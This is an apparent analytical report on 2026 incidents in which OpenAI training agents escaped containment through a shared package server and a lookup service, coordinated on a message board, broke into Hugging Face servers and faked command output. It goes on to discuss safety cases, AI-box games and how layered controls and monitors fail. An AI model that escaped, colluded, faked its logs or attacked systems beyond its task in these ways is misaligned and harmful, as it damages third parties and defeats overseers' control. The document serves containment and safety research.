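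OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, where the agent had tools such as a command line and, for some tasks, a browser. The company set the network rules separately from the container. Some workloads had no internet access, while others needed to install software or read web pages.

The containers got software from an internal package server, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. The server supplied packages from the public registries, so no container had to contact a registry directly. OpenAI could also switch on a web cache, which provided internet content under centrally enforced rules. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and to be able to trace what each model did on the network.

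The containers could not reach the internet directly, but they could reach the package server, which could. The server's software controlled which requests could pass from the containers to the internet. This made the server part of the boundary, although its makers had designed it to distribute software. The same is true of any service that both sides can reach. A flaw in such a service can defeat a well-configured firewall, because the firewall has to let the service's traffic through.

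The server also connected the containers to each other. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but one agent could read anything another wrote on the server, which made the server a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an assessment by staff of METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server to communicate.

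### Warnings from April to July

The first sign came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the package server. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get internet access by attacking the package server, failed, and left a file there by accident.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database that it also could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, so the server became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared login details that allowed them to write files, so they could do this without exploiting any flaw.

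By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package server and information from the message board to reach the internet. The web cache failed on the same day. Agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that had leaked onto the public web, and the cache passed on requests that used them to create content on the site. A read-only filter would have blocked those requests. Around this time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the agents were still using the package server a month later.

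On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

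The agents' activity grew so heavy that the server crashed late on 4 July. Investigators then found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Over the next day, staff blocked the flaw they had found, removed the shared login details and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. They put a rebuilt server in the same position between the containers and the internet, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

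OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The clearest missed chance was probably on 27 June, when responders already knew what the agents were doing with the server. The July repairs were sensible, but they dealt with known flaws and left the agents in contact with the same complicated software. Another flaw, unknown at the time, then reopened the path.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

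The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Agents reached an outside website through it just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

On the night of 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection as intended, but the agent then got out by exploiting flaws in the package server. Blocking direct connections protected very little because the agent could reach the internet through a server it was allowed to use.

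About 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, because the test was meant to measure their full hacking ability.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

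Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. A person taking 30 seconds to approve each action would have needed about 147 hours.

OpenAI's boundary did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

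At 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's internal identity. This alarm led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. They also created connection points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. An attacker inside the boundary could by then alter it and perhaps interfere with the alarm.

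On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

### Blocked tasks and pressure on the boundary

OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 compared with 7/700).

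Part of the reason is that an agent with an impossible task keeps looking for longer, because it can't solve the task and stop. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of being blocked from the effect of working longer, though being blocked is one reason an agent works longer.

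Most of these tasks were probably impossible because of mistakes in the test, so internet access would not have made them solvable as intended. The spreadsheet task of 8 May is better evidence about network boundaries, because in that task the boundary blocked access to the documents the agent needed.

An agent has more incentive to get around a network boundary when its reward depends on a resource the boundary withholds. If it can finish its task with the permitted tools, it has little reason to examine the package server for flaws. If those tools fail, it can only give up or look for another way, and a persistent agent rarely gives up. Often the only things it can reach are the components of the boundary.

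Training can then strengthen the habit of probing for ways around limits. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the site didn't let it set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training program rewarded it for success. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

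The number of blocked agents can be large. ExploitGym experiments in July involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents had shared the 898 tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had solved.

Developers can relieve the pressure without giving agents everything they ask for, which would remove the boundary. They can remove broken tasks, limit how long an agent may work, and reward it for reporting that a resource is missing. They can also make it easy to stop, which the test software failed to do in Anthropic's January incident. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its Codex product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99 per cent.

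These measures matter more after a boundary becomes stricter. When OpenAI cut its research containers off from the package server, any task that still depended on the server was blocked too. Developers therefore have to recheck their tasks whenever they remove a resource.

### The independent assessment

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They describe an effort that was larger and better organised than "cheating" suggests. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

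OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that counts as the correct answer. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got the text.

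OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the text. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents attacked another company to fool a safeguard that did not exist. Explaining plainly how the scoring worked might have prevented this, whereas locking away the answers would not have. The explanation would also have made cheating on the test easier.

The reports also give different figures for impossible tasks. OpenAI counts the 22 per cent of tasks that no model has solved, while Wijk and colleagues cite the test developers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved by exploiting the intended flaw. Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes reach the correct answer without using that flaw.

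The disagreement about logs matters more for containment. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which agents had faked a command's output. All were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but a record that the agent can influence is a poor basis for an investigation. A gateway's log of the actual traffic, kept on a machine that the agent cannot reach, would be harder to falsify.

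The assessment has limits. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so the account of how the boundary failed rests largely on OpenAI's report.

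### Repairs and the September lapse

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, moved all workloads in this research environment into virtual machines and at first blocked all their outbound traffic. It cut off the package server and later removed it from the environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI then redesigned the system with two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. One operates at the sandbox and the other at the wider group of machines, so an agent that takes over its sandbox is still restricted by rules enforced outside it. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary, as agents had begun to do on 19 July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed the network so that no single compromise would give unauthorised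 access to the internet.

The company also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgement after it knew what behaviour to look for.

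On 20 September a model got around its network restrictions again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent working on an information-search task had sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The agent sent them through the service that looks up website addresses, another shared service that both sides could reach.

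It was the first escape OpenAI had reported since the August improvements. Kahn adds that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to that claim when Kahn wrote.

Detection was much faster than in July. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause lasted until 1 October.

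OpenAI has since built a central mechanism for stopping its research models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the mechanism halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 730 actions in two and a half hours but only three in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, however, and 15 minutes of undetected access before it would allow about 73 more actions, so faster detection would now prevent more actions than a faster stop.

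OpenAI had its own models attack the rebuilt boundary. In October it reported that they had escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks.

### How small failure rates add up

A boundary that rarely fails can still be likely to fail at least once over many runs. If each run has an independent probability p of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 test runs. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of an escape over that many runs is 13 per cent. Over a million runs, it is 63 per cent. The failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the chance over a million runs below 1 per cent.

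Few single barriers are that reliable, which is the reason to use two. If each layer fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million runs. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that also defeats the other layer, both fail in at least one run in 10,000 (0.1 × 1/1,000), which is a hundred times as often.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail | Expected escapes in 141,006 runs | Chance of at least one |
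|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 14 | Over 99.9% |

A third layer barely improves the last row if the common cause defeats it too. Reducing the share of common causes from 10 to 1 per cent cuts the expected escapes to about a ninth, so an operator with two layers should look for what they have in common before adding another. The layers might run the same software, take their rules from the same file or trust the same service. In July, the sandbox and the outbound controls both let agents use the package server, so agents got past both through flaws in that server. If both new layers were active in September, they must each have let the lookup traffic through.

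The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but the July agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds. For a given average failure rate, this clustering makes an incident less likely but much larger. If escapes always came in groups of 700, an average of one escape per million runs would mean about a 0.02 per cent chance of an incident in 141,006 runs. Keeping agents from communicating therefore limits the size of a failure even when it doesn't prevent the first escape.

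An operator also has to estimate the failure rate. If a boundary has had no failures in n independent runs, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Testing each layer alone for 3,000 runs could support a rate of one in a thousand for each, but the operator has to attack both at once to learn whether they fail together. The results hold only for the configuration and models tested, and OpenAI warns that ordinary changes to a system often open new gaps by accident.

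## How far isolation can contain a capable system

A boundary that has held in every test may still fail against the next model, so an operator who relies on it needs an argument for why it should hold. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular context.

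### The isolation argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the safety case, a method six British industries already use, to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe over a set period is below a threshold, for example 0.1 per cent.

Clymer and colleagues' isolation argument has two premises. The first is that the AI can affect the world only through a small number of intended channels, and the second is that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Their example is an air-gapped system that interacts only with a few trusted developers. The weights must also be secure, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the isolation.

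The argument that an AI is safe because it is contained does not depend on the AI's intentions. Clymer and colleagues compare a contained AI to a robber in jail, who may want to steal a diamond but cannot get to it.

| Scale | Rating for isolation | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Strong | A leading AI company could put the argument into practice within a year, without fundamental research |
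| Maximum strength | Strong | The argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own |
| Scalability | Weak | The argument does not extend to AI that automates half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies |

The weak rating reflects how little an isolated system could be used for. Clymer and colleagues reason that most cognitive tasks require interaction with the world, so such a system could not do even half of them. (One heading in their appendix rates scalability as moderate, but the explanation under it gives the same reason.) They also see a problem for every argument that relies on restricting an AI. Developers test restrictions with a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its flaws. The red team knows the defences and can try again after each failure, but a superhuman AI might find a plan that the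 team never considered.

Isolation seems to limit a system's usefulness less than claimed. An isolated system could do a great deal of office work if people carried documents in and results out, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models on an offline web. But the more results people carry out and use, the more the safety case depends on those results being safe.

### Channels that nobody intended

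The incidents of 2026 count heavily against the premise that an isolated system has few channels to the outside. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they got out through a package server that the company had not designed as an exit. In the four Claude incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the supposedly isolated tests to the open internet before the models did anything, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

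In both cases the operators did not fully understand what they were securing. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers start by deciding which parts of the world belong to the system and which to its environment. If they leave out something they are responsible for, the safety case never addresses its risks, and if they include too much, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. A safety case should therefore cover the package server, the service that looks up addresses, the testing partner's network and the staff who carry drives, as well as the sandbox itself.

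Long doubts that these engineering methods carry over to advanced AI. One difficulty is that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from someone trying to defeat it. An argument that isolation will contain an AI has to assume that the AI itself may be trying to defeat the isolation.

Engineers can check whether a system has only a few channels to the outside by inspecting its cables, rules and software. It is harder to check whether the system's output is safe, because that also depends on what people do with it.

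### Harm through the intended channels

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows what can happen when a model is deliberately given too much network access. The institute had connected the model to the internet, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

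A much narrower channel can also do harm if it carries programs. If staff review a program written by an air-gapped model and then run it on a connected server, the program can use that server's network access, so the model's work reaches the internet after a delay. If the model wrote 500 programs a week and hid a flaw in one of every hundred, reviewers who caught 95 per cent of the flaws would still miss one every four weeks on average. Operators can limit the damage by running each program in a sandbox with its own allowlist, but they can't sandbox a manager who reads a report and acts on its advice.

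In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider an "oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Isolation cannot make an oracle harmless, because someone has to read its answers for it to be useful. One precaution they discuss is resetting the oracle after each task, so that it cannot learn much about the person asking or carry out a plan over many conversations. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

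Resetting a model's memory only works if the system has nowhere else to save information. An operator who relies on resets therefore also has to clear every shared store, such as OpenAI's package server.

### The AI-box games

An oracle's keeper could also be talked into releasing it. In 2002, Yudkowsky began to test this with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer who expected to refuse to release it played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep taking part but could refuse for any reason, and the AI player could not offer real money or favours. Both agreed to keep the conversation secret. *That Alien Message*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, imagines confined minds tricking their keepers.

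The first two gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky then played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two and stopped.

These results refute the claim that no sensible person would give in. A human player persuaded three of the five gatekeepers using only text, so a more persuasive AI presumably could too. But five games are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

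The gatekeepers also knew that releasing the "AI" would harm nobody, so some may have given in out of curiosity or to reward good play. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can check whether the same arguments would work on trained staff, or whether a second gatekeeper would have prevented the release. Turchin notes another assumption, that the AI in the box is already superintelligent. A weaker system might be caught before it became that persuasive.

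For present systems, human inattention looks like a bigger problem than persuasion. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most testers approved the dangerous command, although nobody was trying to persuade them. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting software, without persuading a gatekeeper.

### A proof about programs that cause harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can correctly determine in every case whether an AI is safe to run, so a program can't be a fully reliable substitute for human judgment.

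The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes another program's code and checks whether that program would finish when given its own code as input. The contrary program runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own code, it would therefore finish if and only if it did not finish. This is a contradiction, so a program that solves the halting problem cannot exist.

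Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T finishes on I.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
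4. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs for ever.
5. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. No program can reveal this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that strict containment requires predicting whether the result will be harmful.

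### What a designer can still check

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can judge every program correctly. A checker can still judge some programs correctly and refuse all the others, just as a gateway refuses any destination that is not on its allowlist. For instance, it could accept only programs with a fixed number of steps, which are certain to finish. But it would also refuse many harmless programs.

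Designers can also limit an AI without predicting its behaviour. If an AI's only output is a lamp that turns red or green, an engineer can inspect the lamp's wiring and confirm that nothing else gets out. This limit holds whatever program the AI runs. Similarly, a timer that cuts the power after an hour guarantees that the program stops, without anyone having to solve the halting problem.

In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it does not cover processor flaws. Still, the proof shows that a small gateway with a few simple functions is a realistic target for verification. A general-purpose package server is much harder to verify because it has many more functions.

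Another reply is that real computers have finite memory. A machine with a finite number of states must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so someone could in principle settle the question by watching for a repeat. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argued that nobody can always determine whether a machine is superintelligent. They used Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other properties of what programs compute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the 2024 paper mentioned in the first section, argues that the theorem does not generally apply to traits of this kind.

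Verifying a channel supports the premise that the system has few channels, but the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues still matters for the premise that its output is safe. A reviewer who has to judge any program an AI might write faces the problem they proved unsolvable in general. The reviewer can instead accept only short, simple programs. Advice is harder to review because nobody has defined harmful advice precisely enough for a proof.

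### Using a powerful system rarely

Turchin makes a more limited case for containment, arguing that many layers of confinement may hold a system of roughly human ability if people use it only a few times, but will not hold a superintelligence. The aim is therefore to keep a system from becoming superintelligent while it is confined.

Turchin gives the example of an oracle that answers 1,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of no disaster overall. A self-driving car needs to be far more reliable. Turchin estimates that it should make fewer than one fatal mistake in 3.6 billion seconds of driving.

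A 10 per cent chance of disaster is still about a hundred times the 0.1 per cent threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Meeting that threshold over 1,000 questions would require a risk of about one in a million per question.

Laboratories also run their models far more than 1,000 times. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If each counted as one use, a 90 per cent chance of no disaster would require a risk below one in 4.6 billion per use. This overstates the requirement, because many of those transcripts probably carried almost no risk of disaster. But it shows that Turchin's plan suits a system that people consult occasionally, not an agent that thousands of people use all day.

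The risk of each use also depends on the system's capability. Turchin suggests that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could answer a billion questions without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be too dangerous to ask even one question. Turchin admits that IQ does not extend that far. The level at which an oracle becomes dangerous is unknown, and probably depends on a combination of skills, knowledge and general problem-solving ability.

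People could ask a powerful system fewer questions by having it write a simpler program, such as one that searches for new drugs, and then using that program instead. But this transfers the risk to the program, which people may run millions of times, so someone would first have to establish that the program was safe.

### Time to notice

Turchin also argues that containment gives operators time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when an AI begins to work against its operators the "treacherous turn". Turchin points out that a system cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so a monitor might catch the decision. This opportunity could last only a millisecond. The monitor would also need to be able to read the system's thoughts, and most neural networks are opaque.

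Confinement also makes it harder for a system to improve itself secretly. Building a model of itself, for example, would more than double its use of computing power, which operators could notice. An escaped system could do the same work on someone else's machines.

A simple model shows how the chance of escape depends on detection time. Suppose an AI needs an average of ten hours to defeat each layer of a boundary, and staff stop it as soon as they detect it. If the hourly chances of success and detection stay constant, the AI gets through one layer undetected with probability D/(D + 10), where D is the average number of hours to detection. For three layers, the probability is (D/(D + 10))³.

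| Average time to detection | Chance of defeating one layer undetected | Chance of defeating three layers undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 days | 97% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 9% | 0.08% |
| 15 minutes | 2% | 0.001% |

The first and last rows use OpenAI's detection times from July and September. Layers that only delay an AI are of little use unless someone is watching it. With the July detection time, even three layers would rarely have held until the AI was detected.

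The lower rows are probably too optimistic. An AI that has learned to avoid the monitor at one layer may also avoid the monitor at the next. Detection helps only if it leads to the AI being stopped, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to do that in September.

### What evidence would support a boundary

To support a claim that a boundary holds, an operator first needs to test it with attackers at least as capable as the system inside, such as the strong models that OpenAI used to attack its own environment. A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may not have tried its hardest. Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do. They suggest training a model on demonstrations of the task to see whether the ability appears.

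Testers should also assume that an inner layer has already failed. They can give an agent full control of its sandbox and see whether the outer layer still holds. Testing the layers separately takes fewer runs to support a very low failure rate. Suppose the sandbox survives 3,000 runs, and the outer layer survives another 3,000 that start with the agent in control of the sandbox. Each result supports a failure rate below one in a thousand, and multiplying these limits gives a combined rate below one in a million. Supporting the same rate by testing both layers together would take three million runs instead of 6,000.

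This method also addresses much of the problem of common causes, because it measures how the outer layer performs when the sandbox has failed. But the simulated failure has to resemble a real one. An agent that controls its sandbox has different access from one that controls a shared server, so testers should start from both positions. Starting a test with an agent in control of its virtual machine might have exposed the route through OpenAI's package server earlier.

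Clymer and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring after approval, which evaluators should withdraw as soon as new evidence invalidates the safety case.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

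*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, describes what the documents should cover. For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of protection around both the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, continuous attacks by a red team, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Training should pause automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the safety case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run at once.

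Another member of the team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the people responsible for the training run must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

These rules would have been useful in June, when responders knew that agents were misusing the package server but let the test continue. However, the colleague who writes a dissenting report and the leaders with a veto all work for the company. Clymer and colleagues recommend a more independent check, in which outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and a regulator or other evaluator considers it alongside the developer's safety case.

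### Low risk because of limited capability

A present-day safety case can depend heavily on what the models cannot do. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Sandboxes appear later, among several measures for blocking harmful actions. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, widespread, undiscovered misalignment.

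METR's reviewers were less confident in the safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

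The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. "Limited" here means unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The models covered by the report include Mythos 5, which had already broken into a real company's database.

A safety case that depends on limited capability needs a new assessment each time the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data and again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
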